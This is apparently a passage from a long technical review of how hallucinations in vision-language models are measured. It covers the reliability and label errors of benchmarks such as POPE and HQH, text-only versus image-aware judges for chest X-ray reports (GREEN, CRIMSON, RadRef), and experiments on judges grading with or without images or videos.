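POPE's scores hardly change when researchers repeat the test, but its parallel-forms reliability is only 0.36. For the parallel version, Yan and colleagues turned each question into a negative one with the opposite answer. The 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP fell from 83% accuracy to 50%. It had answered "yes" to 46% of the original questions, but it did so for only 1% of the negative ones, although "yes" was correct for half of them. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost only 2.5 points. (The paper's appendix lists these results under AMBER, but recalculating the correlations shows that the POPE and AMBER columns are swapped.)

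The 0.36 is weaker evidence against POPE than it seems, because the two forms don't test quite the same ability. A model that can see whether there is a dog may still answer wrongly when asked whether there is no dog.

In captioning, the problem is that a small change in the prompt can greatly change the length of the answer. One InstructBLIP model wrote 105 words on average for AMBER's original prompt and 10 for the reworded one, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* also finds that existing methods give inconsistent results when instructions produce descriptions of very different lengths.

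HQH's test-retest figure looks much better than MMHal-Bench's, but it has 4,000 questions to MMHal-Bench's 96, and longer tests give more stable scores. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of a test that is *m* times as long:

new reliability = *mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

For HQH cut down to 96 questions, *m* is 0.024 and the predicted reliability is about 0.92. That is not far above MMHal-Bench's 0.88, so most of the difference between MMHal-Bench and the full HQH could come from length. Length explains less of GAVIE's lower reliability, because GAVIE has 1,000 questions and the formula predicts 0.99 for an HQH of that size, compared with GAVIE's 0.91. Three of GAVIE's top five models changed between two runs, although the top five scores in each run were within half a point of each other.

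### Faulty questions and annotations

Yan and colleagues found that more than 10% of the content in POPE and in AMBER's yes-or-no questions was invalid. They mostly blame the annotations in COCO, a large public dataset of photographs with labelled objects. Neuhaus and Hein independently rechecked POPE and found that about 15% of the answer keys were wrong or ambiguous, which fits this estimate.

Answer keys that wrongly list an object as present can hide hallucinations. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the answer key for the version of POPE that picks absent objects at random, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models. For InternVL2.5-26B, it rose from 60 to 111.

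Other papers have found similar problems in POPE. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) corrected labels that listed a plate as a bowl and a computer monitor as a television. It also removed questions that people could not settle, such as whether a table holding a bag and no food is a dining table. *DASH* (2025) rechecked the few false "yes" answers that newer models still gave on POPE, and found that so many came from label errors that the benchmark has few real mistakes left to measure.

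Better annotations help but don't fully solve the problem. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) switched to COCO-ReM, a corrected set of annotations, and found that even these became less reliable for images with more than ten objects. A judge that works from an object list therefore has the least reliable list for crowded scenes, where a model has the most to describe.

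Error rates can be much lower. In *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a test for systems that detect hallucinations in captions, the researchers checked 539 labelled sentences against the images and considered 97% of the labels correct. They were checking their own benchmark, though.

### Why the graded scores did badly

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, designed GAVIE to work without human-written answers. Its judge, a text-only GPT-4, scores each answer separately for accuracy and relevancy to the instruction. It receives captions and positions for small regions of the image, typically 21, instead of the image itself. One such caption is "an orange bucket on the ground".

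GPT-4 also wrote the questions from text of this kind, and some deliberately ask about things that are not in the image. Liu, Lin and colleagues removed questions about facial expressions because the captions don't record them, but a model can still mention a smile when asked about something else. Ten experts checked 500 of the question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written for the full dataset and found 85% of the answers acceptable. This gives a rough idea of how often a language model makes mistakes when it works from captions.

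Yan and colleagues think graded scores did badly because current language models cannot consistently grade the degree of hallucination. The judge's reading ability also seems to have been a large part of the problem, since criterion validity rose from 0.45 to 0.75 on MMHal-Bench and from 0.31 to 0.79 on GAVIE when GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5. Other details may have changed between versions of the paper, but a better judge alone would not have fixed a gap in the reference.

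In the paper's own examples of bad grading, the judge also made reading errors, missing mistakes it could have caught without the image. On MMHal-Bench, a model answered that an iPod was larger than an iPhone, but the human answer described two iPods and no iPhone. The judge gave the model's answer a 5, meaning no hallucination. On GAVIE, the question was about an item with an NYPD logo. The model's answer called it an "NYPT" logo, and the judge gave the answer 10 for accuracy.

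The scores also measure something slightly different from the human verdicts. People only decided whether an answer contained a hallucination, whereas MMHal-Bench's score also depends on how informative the answer is, so even a perfect judge's scores would not correlate perfectly with the human verdicts. GAVIE may have had a related problem in the first version of the audit, where Qwen-VL had the lowest accuracy score of 19 models but the lowest hallucination rate on HQH. Qwen-VL tends to answer briefly, with captions averaging 10 words on AMBER, and GPT-3.5 may have scored fuller answers higher.

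### Matching the key and counting the extras

HQH replaces the graded score with two simpler tasks. The judge decides whether the main answer matches the key, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image, which it still does not see. The questions cover eight topics, such as counting, colour and spatial relations, and the researchers reviewed all of them by hand.

The second task deals with an error that answer matching misses. In an example from POPE, a model correctly said there was a backpack in the picture, but added that it was on the ground next to a truck. POPE counted the answer as correct, although a woman was wearing the backpack and there was no truck.

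HQH's results for 30 models show how much these additions can matter. These are five of them:

| Model | Main answer wrong | Extra false claims per answer | Overall hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0% | 0.25 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| MiniCPM-Llama2-v2.5 | 38.0% | 0.35 | 52.5% |

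If the overall rate counts every answer with either kind of error, 14.5% of MiniCPM's answers were correct on the main point but added something false. That is 23% of its otherwise correct answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. MiniCPM ranks fifth by main answers and tenth overall.

However, the HQH prompt printed in the paper's appendix is unclear about how to treat details that the reference does not mention. It includes a warning that the image information may be incomplete, but its definition of hallucination covers details "not grounded in the provided information". In one example, the question is what some horses are doing, and the key is "walking". The model answered that they were standing in a field, with a tree behind them and buildings in the distance. The judge flagged the answer because the image information did not mention buildings. The verdict was right, since "standing" conflicts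 with the key, but the judge's explanation did not mention that conflict, and the judge could not check whether there were buildings.

Grading without the image may also have affected the results by topic. In the first version of HQH, some questions asked models to list the main things in an image, and the judge had a caption and region descriptions but no answer key. The average hallucination rate on these questions was 60%, compared with about 29% on questions about actions. Models may invent more when they make lists. But a list also makes many claims that the caption and descriptions may not cover, so the judge could have counted some objects that were in the image as hallucinations.

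The counts in the table have the same ambiguity, because a wordy model's extra claims may be invented or merely missing from the reference. To find out which, people would need to check a sample of the claims against the images, including some that the judge did not count.

### What a correlation across models leaves out

HQH's criterion validity of 0.96 does not resolve this question, because it is a correlation. Suppose people find hallucinations in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of four models' answers, and a judge flags 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The correlation is 1, even though the judge's rates are all double the human ones.

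The same is true of much worse judges. The earlier formula for the share of answers a judge flags can be rearranged as

*f* = (1 − specificity) + *J* × *θ*

where *θ* is the true hallucination rate and *J* is Youden's *J*. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, this is a straight line. With enough answers, any judge with *J* above zero would then have a correlation close to 1. That includes the judge from the hypothetical benchmark B, which missed most of the hallucinated answers.

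A high correlation is still useful because it suggests that the judge's error rates don't vary much between models in ways that would change the ranking. Percent agreement on a pooled sample cannot show this. For a benchmark meant only to rank models, this consistency matters more than accurate hallucination rates.

How far the ranking can be trusted depends on how different the models are. The 19 audited models that appear in HQH's main results have overall hallucination rates from 40% to 86%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. At that spread, a correlation of 0.96 leaves the judge's rates scattered around the best-fitting line by about

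13 × √(1 − 0.96²) ≈ 3.6 points

If the models' rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same scatter would reduce the correlation to about 0.64. The five best models on HQH are within 5.2 points of each other, so the benchmark's success with a wide range of models is weak evidence that it ranks these five correctly. Some of the scatter probably comes from the human results, which cover only 100 questions.

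Those human results may also be less solid than they seem. According to the first version of the paper, one expert graded every model's answers to the sampled questions, and each benchmark took about three hours. With 18 or 19 models, that is about six seconds per answer, including the time to look at the image. Six seconds may be enough to check "yes, there is a dog", but it is very little time to check a 100-word caption. And with only one grader, we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed.

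Yan and colleagues designed both HQH and the framework on which it scores well, and they supplied the human grades. Other teams have confirmed the label errors in POPE and the effect of caption length, but those findings concern the older benchmarks. HQH's questions and code are public, so outsiders could repeat its criterion test with several graders and publish each grader's verdict on every answer.

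## Radiology reports graded against another report

A vision-language model that writes chest X-ray reports can miss a collapsed lung or describe a tumour that isn't there, so grading mistakes matter more here than on a benchmark of street photographs. Most automatic graders compare the model's report with a reference, usually a radiologist's report on the same X-ray, without seeing the image. One widely used grader, GREEN, agrees fairly closely with radiologists who compared the same pairs of reports, also without the X-rays. In two tests where radiologists did see the X-rays, GREEN predicted their judgments little better than chance, and the radiologists often disagreed with each other.

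### How GREEN grades a report

In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a language model with about 7 billion parameters to imitate its analyses. Each pair had a reference report and a candidate report to be graded. Some candidates came from a report-writing model, while others were reports from the same collections or altered copies of the reference.

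The judge lists the candidate's errors under six categories and sorts them into clinically significant ones, which could change a patient's care, and insignificant ones. It also lists the findings on which the two reports match. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or 0 if nothing matches. Insignificant errors have no effect on it.

In one of the paper's examples, the reference report describes faint infiltrates (hazy patches) in the upper middle part of the right lung field, and the candidate report puts them in the upper dorsal part. GPT-4 counted this as one significant error and found three matches, which gives a score of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. One of the matches was the phrase "No other notable findings". The candidate also changed "faint" to "subpleural". GPT-4 did not mention this difference in its analysis, although it could have found it from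 the text alone.

Every category depends on the reference being right, so a correct candidate can lose points in all six.

| GREEN's error category | How a correct report could trigger it |
|---|---|
| False finding | the radiologist missed the finding or left it out |
| Missing finding | the radiologist reported something that isn't there |
| Wrong location | the radiologist named the wrong side |
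| Wrong severity | the radiologist called a moderate finding severe |
| Comparison that the reference lacks | the radiologist didn't mention the earlier scan |
| Missing comparison with an earlier scan | the model never received the earlier scan |

The prompt also instructs the judge to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. This conflicts with the first two categories, which cover findings that appear in only one.

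### What the radiologists compared

Ostmeier and colleagues tested GREEN on a public dataset, which Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. Six radiologists, all co-investigators of the study, counted the errors in 200 candidate reports, four for each of 50 X-ray studies. They used the same six categories and the same division into significant and insignificant errors.

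The radiologists saw a survey page with the original report at the top and the four candidates below it in random order. The researchers withheld the X-rays so they could compare automatic metrics with people who had the same information. ReXVal is therefore a good test of how well a judge compares two reports, but it can't show whether the original report was right or complete. If the original missed a nodule (a small rounded spot that can be an early cancer) and a candidate mentioned it, the radiologists would have had to count it as a false finding.

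ReXVal's candidate reports were real reports on other patients. The researchers selected each one because it scored highly against the original report on one of four older metrics. The candidates' mistakes may therefore differ from those a model makes when it misreads an image.

The usual measure of agreement here is Kendall's tau, the share of report pairs that the judge and the radiologists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. GREEN's score reached 0.63 against the radiologists' total error counts (95% interval 0.56 to 0.69), which means the two ranked about 80% of pairs in the same order if there were no ties. A simple count of the errors GREEN found did better, at 0.79. Ostmeier and colleagues' table gives 0.81 for agreement between the experts, although their text gives a range of 0.48 to 0.64.

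Much of this agreement may come from report length. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found in *RadRef* that across all 200 reports, length alone had a tau of 0.55 with the radiologists' error counts, presumably because longer reports contain more statements that can differ. They therefore compared only candidate reports for the same X-ray, counting false and missing findings. GREEN then had a tau of 0.40 and chose the better report in 73.9% of the pairs it didn't score as ties.

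Ostmeier and colleagues also ran a test in which two radiologists did see the X-ray. For each of 100 cases, the radiologists chose the better of two reports from a small image-captioning model. In the cases where both chose the same report, GREEN scored that report higher 62% of the time. The interval, 49% to 75%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. The published percentages fit about 53 such cases. If so, the radiologists agreed barely more often than chance, perhaps because both reports were often poor.

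### Findings missing from the reference

Radiologists' reports are probably better references than ordinary captions, because they are meant to record any abnormality that matters for the patient. When a report on a chest X-ray doesn't mention a large tumour, there usually isn't one. But radiologists do miss things. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites error rates as high as 15% to 20% under heavy workloads in Chinese hospitals, and 3% to 5% of those errors create a real risk of delayed diagnosis or harm. These figures cover all kinds of errors, so the share of reports that miss a visible finding is presumably lower.

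Newer metrics can sharply lower a model's score for correctly reporting a finding the radiologist missed. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) defines any abnormal finding that appears only in the candidate report as a hallucination. Its judge, GPT-5.2, weights each finding by its importance given the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Urgent findings have a weight of 1, non-urgent findings that change treatment 0.5, minor ones 0.25, and expected or harmless ones 0.

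Suppose a radiologist misses a nodule and writes a normal report. A model that also misses it gets CRIMSON's top score of 1. A model that finds it has a false finding with a weight of 0.5 and no correct findings, so its score is

−0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ −0.33

If both models match the reference on three normal findings, GREEN scores them 1 and 0.75. GREEN and CRIMSON both rank the models in the wrong order, but the gap is larger with CRIMSON because it gives no credit for individual normal findings.

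If both reports miss a nodule, a text-only judge cannot detect the omission. It also cannot detect when the model's report is better than the radiologist's, because the radiologist's report gets full marks by definition.

Many omissions are deliberate. Radiologists differ in whether they list normal findings and harmless changes, such as wear in an older person's spine. Baharoon and colleagues therefore give these no weight, which seems sensible. This removes some of the noise from reporting style, but it doesn't help when one report mentions a nodule and the other doesn't.

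Judges also differ in whether they treat an unmentioned finding as absent. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. Text-only judges then used the checklist to decide whether a sentence from a report was supported. When the sentence correctly ruled out a finding that the checklist did not mention, such as "no pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), Gemma-3-4B accepted it 1% of the time and Phi-4-mini 97% of the time. The comparison included six other judges, among them MedGemma, a medical model, which accepted 79%.

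Vosoughi and colleagues then entered every unmentioned finding as absent. All the judges except Gemma-3-4B now accepted at least 97% of the correct sentences, but they also accepted 90% to 97.5% of sentences that ruled out a finding the patient had. As in the earlier calculation with *q*, a rule about unmentioned claims reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The labels in this study came from software that processed the original reports, so a radiologist's omission could make a label wrong too.

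### The same findings in different words

In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on the way a radiologist writes. They used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite reference reports in up to 12 ways, for example by condensing the normal findings or adding headings, while keeping the clinical meaning. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found a difference that could change treatment in only six pairs.

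In one case, a model missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless scar) but correctly reported several normal findings. GREEN scored its report 0.833 against the original reference, a score consistent with five matches and one significant error. The rewritten reference summarized the normal findings more briefly. GREEN then found no matches, so the score fell to 0.

Such changes can also reorder models. Jeong, Li and colleagues compared two models, Libra and CheXOne, on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. They scored them with RadCliQ, a metric that combines several older ones. Libra clearly beat CheXOne with the original references. Across the 12 rewritten sets, Libra clearly won twice, tied four times and clearly lost six times. CRIMSON was the most stable of the five main metrics, followed by GREEN.

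Jeong, Li and colleagues recommend scoring models against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary. This is an easy way to find out whether a ranking depends on writing style. But rewrites of one report all have the same clinical content, so a nodule missing from the original is missing from all 12 rewrites. Detecting the omission would require a second radiologist's independent report or the X-ray.

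The reference can also be incomplete because researchers often grade only the "Findings" section. Some radiologists put some of their findings under "Impression", which the judge isn't given.

### Comparisons with earlier scans

Radiologists usually compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged" or "new since last week". A model that receives only the current image has no basis for these comparisons, but GREEN can still penalize it for omitting them. One of the typical errors in the paper's sample output is a candidate report's failure to mention that a disease had not progressed. Many findings don't change between scans, so a model that writes "unchanged" without seeing the earlier images will often match the reference, and this kind of grading can reward it for making up the comparison.

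One remedy is to clean the references. *MedHEval (2025)* took 500 pairs of X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR and used GPT-4 to remove findings that came from the patient's history, leaving 490 pairs after people checked the results. Many older metrics have the opposite problem of generally overlooking changes over time, according to *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation (2025)*. They are less likely to penalize a model for lacking the earlier scan, but may also fail to penalize it for making up a comparison.

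Giving the judge the current X-ray would not fully solve this. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, the report-writing model MAIRA-2 stated that a chest tube had been removed and referred to an earlier PET-CT scan. The current X-ray can show that there is no tube, but not that there used to be one. A judge also needs the patient's earlier scans or records to check such statements.

### Radiologists with the X-ray in front of them

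Schwartz and colleagues asked two radiologists to count the errors in 200 reports on 100 X-rays while looking at the images. Radiologists wrote half of the reports, and two models, MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad, wrote the rest.

The two radiologists' error counts had an intraclass correlation of 0.21 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.33), so only about a fifth of the variation in a single radiologist's counts came from real differences between reports. The rest came from the radiologist or from chance. When they ranked the two reports on each X-ray by missed findings, their tau was 0.39. That is lower than any of the ReXVal experts' figures, but the studies used different reports and different calculations. Still, agreement on ReXVal may be higher partly because comparing two texts is easier than having to interpret an X-ray first.

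Radiologists can also disagree about whether an error matters. *RadMatch (2026)* inserted errors into reports that were all intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists reviewed the reports and rated 71% of the hallucinations they detected as insignificant. GREEN gives a report with three matches and one error a score of 0.75 if the error is significant and 1 if it isn't.

### Grading with the X-ray

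Schwartz and colleagues developed RadRef, a metric that needs no reference report. A vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, answers two opposite questions about each of 69 possible findings, such as whether there is fluid around the lung and whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the two answers limits the effect of any tendency to say yes. A second model writes five descriptions of the X-ray, which can raise the estimated probability of a finding. A language model then determines which findings the report asserts, denies or leaves out. An assertion earns credit if the estimated probability is above 75%, and a denial earns credit if it is below 25%. The report earns no credit for a finding that it leaves out but the X-ray clearly shows.

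On ReXVal, RadRef chose the better report in 73.1% of the pairs it didn't score as ties, compared with 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON. But RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of pairs, and counting ties as half right lowers its result to 64.3%. ReXVal is also an unfair test for a judge that has the image, because the radiologists treated the original report as correct. If RadRef correctly detected a nodule that the original report missed, its agreement with the radiologists would fall.

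The study in which radiologists could see the X-rays is a better test. Schwartz and colleagues compared how well each metric's ranking of the 100 model-written reports matched a ranking by each radiologist's error count. Guessing would score 50%.

| Metric or person | Has the X-ray | Missed findings, radiologist 1 | Missed findings, radiologist 2 | False findings, radiologist 1 | False findings, radiologist 2 |
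|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | no | 61.0% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| CRIMSON | no | 63.1% | 49.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| RadRef | yes | 64.1% | 53.0% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| RadRef's separate score for false findings | yes | not applicable | not applicable | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| The other radiologist | yes | 65.6% | 62.7% | 71.0% | 57.5% |

Having the X-ray made little difference on missed findings. On false findings, CRIMSON without the X-ray did far better than RadRef, and it agreed with each radiologist more often than the other radiologist did. This is good evidence that a capable judge can use a radiologist's report in place of the X-ray when looking for false findings. The result may overstate this, though, because the two radiologists saw the original report, unlabelled, next to the model's report, and it could have influenced what they counted as false.

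RadRef's results also depend heavily on the vision model. With the smaller MedGemma-4B, agreement on ReXVal fell from 73.1% to 43.3%, which is below chance. In a separate set of 500 studies, RadRef scored 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports below an empty report, even with the larger model. Some of those reports may contain real mistakes, and nobody has checked them, but errors by the vision model seem a likelier explanation for most of the low scores. A later section covers judges that receive an image and make little use of it.

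Text-only metrics also handle empty reports poorly. In a test on 150 X-rays, an empty report outscored MAIRA-2's report 54.7% of the time with CRIMSON and 10.7% with GREEN, counting ties as half. CRIMSON treats an empty report as a normal one, which scores 0 if the reference contains an important abnormality and 1 if it contains none. MAIRA-2's report can score lower than an empty one if it includes abnormalities that the reference lacks. That penalty is reasonable if MAIRA-2 invented them, but it also favors models that leave out findings a radiologist might have missed.

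### Why hospitals might still grade from reports alone

Developers give privacy as one reason for small text-only judges. Hospitals can run GREEN on their own computers instead of sending patients' reports to an outside company, and Baharoon and colleagues trained a version of MedGemma to imitate CRIMSON for the same purpose. Privacy is a good reason to run a judge locally, but not to leave out the image, since a hospital can also run a vision model locally.

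Speed is a better argument for comparing reports. GREEN takes about one second per report when it processes several at once. RadRef answers 138 questions and generates five descriptions for each X-ray, but it can reuse the results for every report on the same image. CRIMSON's results on false findings are probably the strongest reason to keep comparing reports, at least until vision models improve.

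Schwartz and colleagues point out that when a hospital uses a model to draft its reports, a text-only judge has nothing to compare a new draft with, because no radiologist has written a report yet. Waiting for the final report helps only if the radiologist writes it independently. If the radiologist starts from the draft and also overlooks a nodule that the model missed, the final report will have the same omission and the judge will not detect it.

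## The same judge with the image, with a description and with neither

RadRef, which received the X-ray, matched radiologists' counts of missed findings about as well as graders that did not receive it. But these graders are different systems, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the image. Measuring that effect requires one judge to grade the same answers with the image, with a description and with neither. In the closest published experiment, from 2024, a description helped GPT-4V score single answers but made almost no difference when GPT-4V chose the better of two. The most likely reason is that people's preferences often depend on qualities visible in the text. If so, high agreement with those preferences is weak evidence that a judge can catch hallucinations without the image.

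### GPT-4V under three conditions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected about 17,000 answers from six vision-language models to questions about photographs, charts, maths problems, web pages and other images. Six members of the team graded the answers. The judge models had to score single answers from 1 to 5, choose the better of two answers or call a tie, and rank several answers.

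The judge saw the image in most of the experiments. For a smaller sample of 612 single answers, 425 pairs and 110 sets to rank, it received either a detailed description or nothing in place of the image.

| What GPT-4V received | Correlation with human scores | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, pairs without ties | Ranking error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (main sample) | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.361 |
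| Description | 0.435 | 0.544 | 0.878 | 0.400 |
| Neither | 0.299 | 0.491 | 0.868 | 0.394 |

The description helped the judge grade single answers. The 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.37 to 0.50 with a description and 0.22 to 0.37 without one, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The description added only one percentage point on pairs without ties and nothing on rankings.

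The first row comes from a much larger sample, with over 5,000 scores and 8,000 pairs, and the two samples may not contain the same mix of questions. Chen and colleagues describe the smaller sample as 10% of the original data, but its 425 pairs are only about 5% of the 8,256 in the main sample. They added four of their 14 datasets during peer review, so the smaller sample may come from the first ten alone. With the image, GPT-4V did better on those ten than on all 14, with a correlation of 0.557 and an accuracy of 0.806 on pairs without ties. The description recovered about half of what GPT-4V lost on single answers without the image if the comparison uses those ten datasets, and about 70% if it uses the averages for all 14.

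### Why the judge with no image seems to win

Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4V did better on pairs without ties when it had a description than when it had the image. They suggest that language models could judge such answers if they had comprehensive descriptions. But GPT-4V also did better with neither the image nor a description than it did with the image, so the description can't explain the advantage.

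Ties may explain some of it. Every correct verdict on a pair without a tie also counts as correct in the results for all pairs, so pairs without ties made up at most 0.544/0.878 = 62% of the total with a description and at most 0.491/0.868 = 57% with neither source. The paper doesn't explain whether a pair is dropped only when people call a tie or also when the judge does. If the judge's ties also remove pairs, a judge without the image could call a tie whenever it was unsure and improve its accuracy on the rest.

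Without an image or description, GPT-4V also returned usable verdicts on only 355 of the 425 pairs, compared with all 425 when it had descriptions. Chen and colleagues skipped an item if the judge repeatedly refused or gave its answer in the wrong format. Refusing to judge an unseen image is sensible, but the remaining pairs may have been easier. Counting the missing verdicts as mistakes would lower accuracy on all pairs with neither image nor description from 49% to 41%.

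The one-point gap could also easily be due to chance. Even with as many tie-free pairs as possible, its 95% interval extends at least six points either way if the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent. GPT-4V's verdicts also varied when Chen and colleagues repeated the pair task six times with the image. It gave the same verdict in more than half of the runs for only 67.5% of pairs.

### Descriptions did not help weaker judges

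According to the paper's text, language models improved significantly with descriptions. Its example is a correlation of 0.435 for GPT-4V. The three older language models in the same table mostly did worse.

| Judge | Correlation, description | Correlation, neither | Pairs without ties, description | Pairs without ties, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.060 | 0.126 | 0.550 | 0.537 |
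| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.054 | 0.151 | 0.543 | 0.731 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.154 | 0.223 | 0.591 | 0.644 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.785 | 0.758 |

Across all four measures, descriptions made the three language models worse in nine of 12 comparisons. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Mixtral's 19-point drop on pairs probably isn't. A long description gives the judge more text to read and compare, and these models may not have been able to use it. Descriptions did help GPT-4V on single answers, and they made little difference to Gemini.

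The paper also contradicts itself about which models wrote the descriptions. The methods section names GPT-4V, but the results section names LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, which can't take images as input. Those three were judges in the experiment, so the results section almost certainly names them by mistake.

If GPT-4V wrote the descriptions, any mistake it made in reading the image would carry over into its verdicts as judge. As with RefoMB, the descriptions could also favour GPT-4V's own answers, which were among those it graded. Here, nobody seems to have corrected the descriptions before the grading.

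### Preferences that show in the text

In their prompt, Chen and colleagues ask the judge to consider relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and level of detail. Checking accuracy usually requires the image, but a reader can often assess the other four from the question and the answers.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who holds the career touchdown record for the Seattle Seahawks, according to a bar chart. Both answers name Shaun Alexander, with 112 touchdowns, and one adds that Steve Largent is second with 101. GPT-4V preferred the answer with the extra detail, while Gemini rated them equal. Neither verdict depends much on the chart unless the figure for Largent is wrong.

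Another example asks for the year at the top of a magazine. All four answers say 2014, but one gives the end of the printed date range as 10 June and another as 1 June. A judge with only the text can tell that these dates conflict, but not which is right. GPT-4V, which had the image, ranked the 1 June answer last because of the date. It gave first place to the 10 June answer, which it had written itself.

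If most pairs resemble the Seahawks example, a judge can match people's preferences on most of them without the image. If the text revealed the preferred answer in 75% of pairs and the judge guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be 87.5%, close to GPT-4V's. But it would still do no better than chance on pairs where the choice depended on the image.

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that answers alone can predict preferences. They trained reward models, which learn to give preferred answers higher scores, on three sets of paired answers about images. They then repeated the training and testing without the images.

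| Dataset | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

Each pair in POVID contains a good answer and a worse one made by adding hallucinations to it. A model that never received an image could identify the worse answer 99.5% of the time. Li and colleagues found that the added hallucinations often came with descriptive details that had nothing to do with the question, so the model could learn to penalize those details instead of checking whether they were true. A text-only judge could therefore get a nearly perfect score on such a test and still miss an invented object, such as a metal scale at a market stall.

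These patterns didn't carry over well to other data. Even with images in training and testing, the reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. Answer length explains only part of the pattern, because text-only models remained accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

Newer judges also gain little from seeing the image on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the image raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.5% for GPT-4o and from 64.9% to 66.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The image may rarely matter for these preferences, or the judges may use it poorly, and overall accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

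A judge can have similar accuracy with and without the image but give different verdicts. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested 13 judges on labelling sentences, a task for which the accompanying images were irrelevant. Attaching an image changed about 15% of the labels, but agreement with people stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% because gains on some sentences cancelled losses on others. GPT-4V's 0.878 and 0.868 could hide similar offsetting changes. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues would need to report how often the verdict changed on the same pair.

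The image matters more when the judge has to decide whether an answer is correct. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without a reference, on answers whose correctness was known from existing datasets. Replacing the image with a blank one made the judges worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition. Deciding whether an answer is correct is closer to a hallucination judge's task than choosing which answer people prefer. Even with the image, however, the judges were right only 58.3% of the time on average.

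### Video judges and judges with the correct answer

A correct answer can help a judge more than the visual evidence does, especially if the judge is poor at interpreting that evidence. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) compared judges that received a video with text-only judges that received a reference answer. Its main dataset has 2,400 questions about 217 videos averaging 22 seconds. Five models answered the questions, and the judges scored the answers from 1 to 5.

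Five judges received the video without a reference answer. GPT-3.5 received the reference answer without the video, as did a group of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents. The agents discussed each answer over several rounds, and another language model then decided the score. Liu and Zhang call this a debate, though it has no opposing sides.

The judges differed most visibly on questions about things that are not in the video. One such question asks how children interact with flowers in a video that contains neither. These are the average scores on the category for two of the answering models:

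| Judge | Received | Video-ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4o mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | video | 4.00 | 3.69 |
| LLaMA-VID | video | 3.83 | 3.43 |
| InternVL2 | video | 3.03 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | video | 2.40 | 2.63 |
| GPT-4o | video | 2.07 | 3.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | reference answer | 1.62 | 3.74 |
| Agents' discussion | reference answer | 1.56 | 2.79 |

Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID gave nearly everything a high score and ranked the weaker model first. GPT-3.5, an old model that couldn't see the video, separated the two models most clearly. This case favours a text-only judge, because it can read in the reference answer that the children and flowers aren't there.

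The leniency also appeared on a second dataset, where Video-LLaVA gave 3,917 of 4,000 answers a score of 4. Extra training on video understanding barely changed this pattern, so poor perception may not be the only cause.

Liu and Zhang took the agents' discussion as the benchmark and used weighted kappa to measure how closely the other judges agreed with it. GPT-4o with the video averaged about 0.41 across the 11 question categories, ranging from 0.23 to 0.60. It reached 0.44 on the second dataset. Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID were close to zero, as expected from judges that give almost every answer the same score. Some of the other published figures are unreliable. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, agreement is identical for two answering models in all 11 categories, and one of the averages is about ten times too small.

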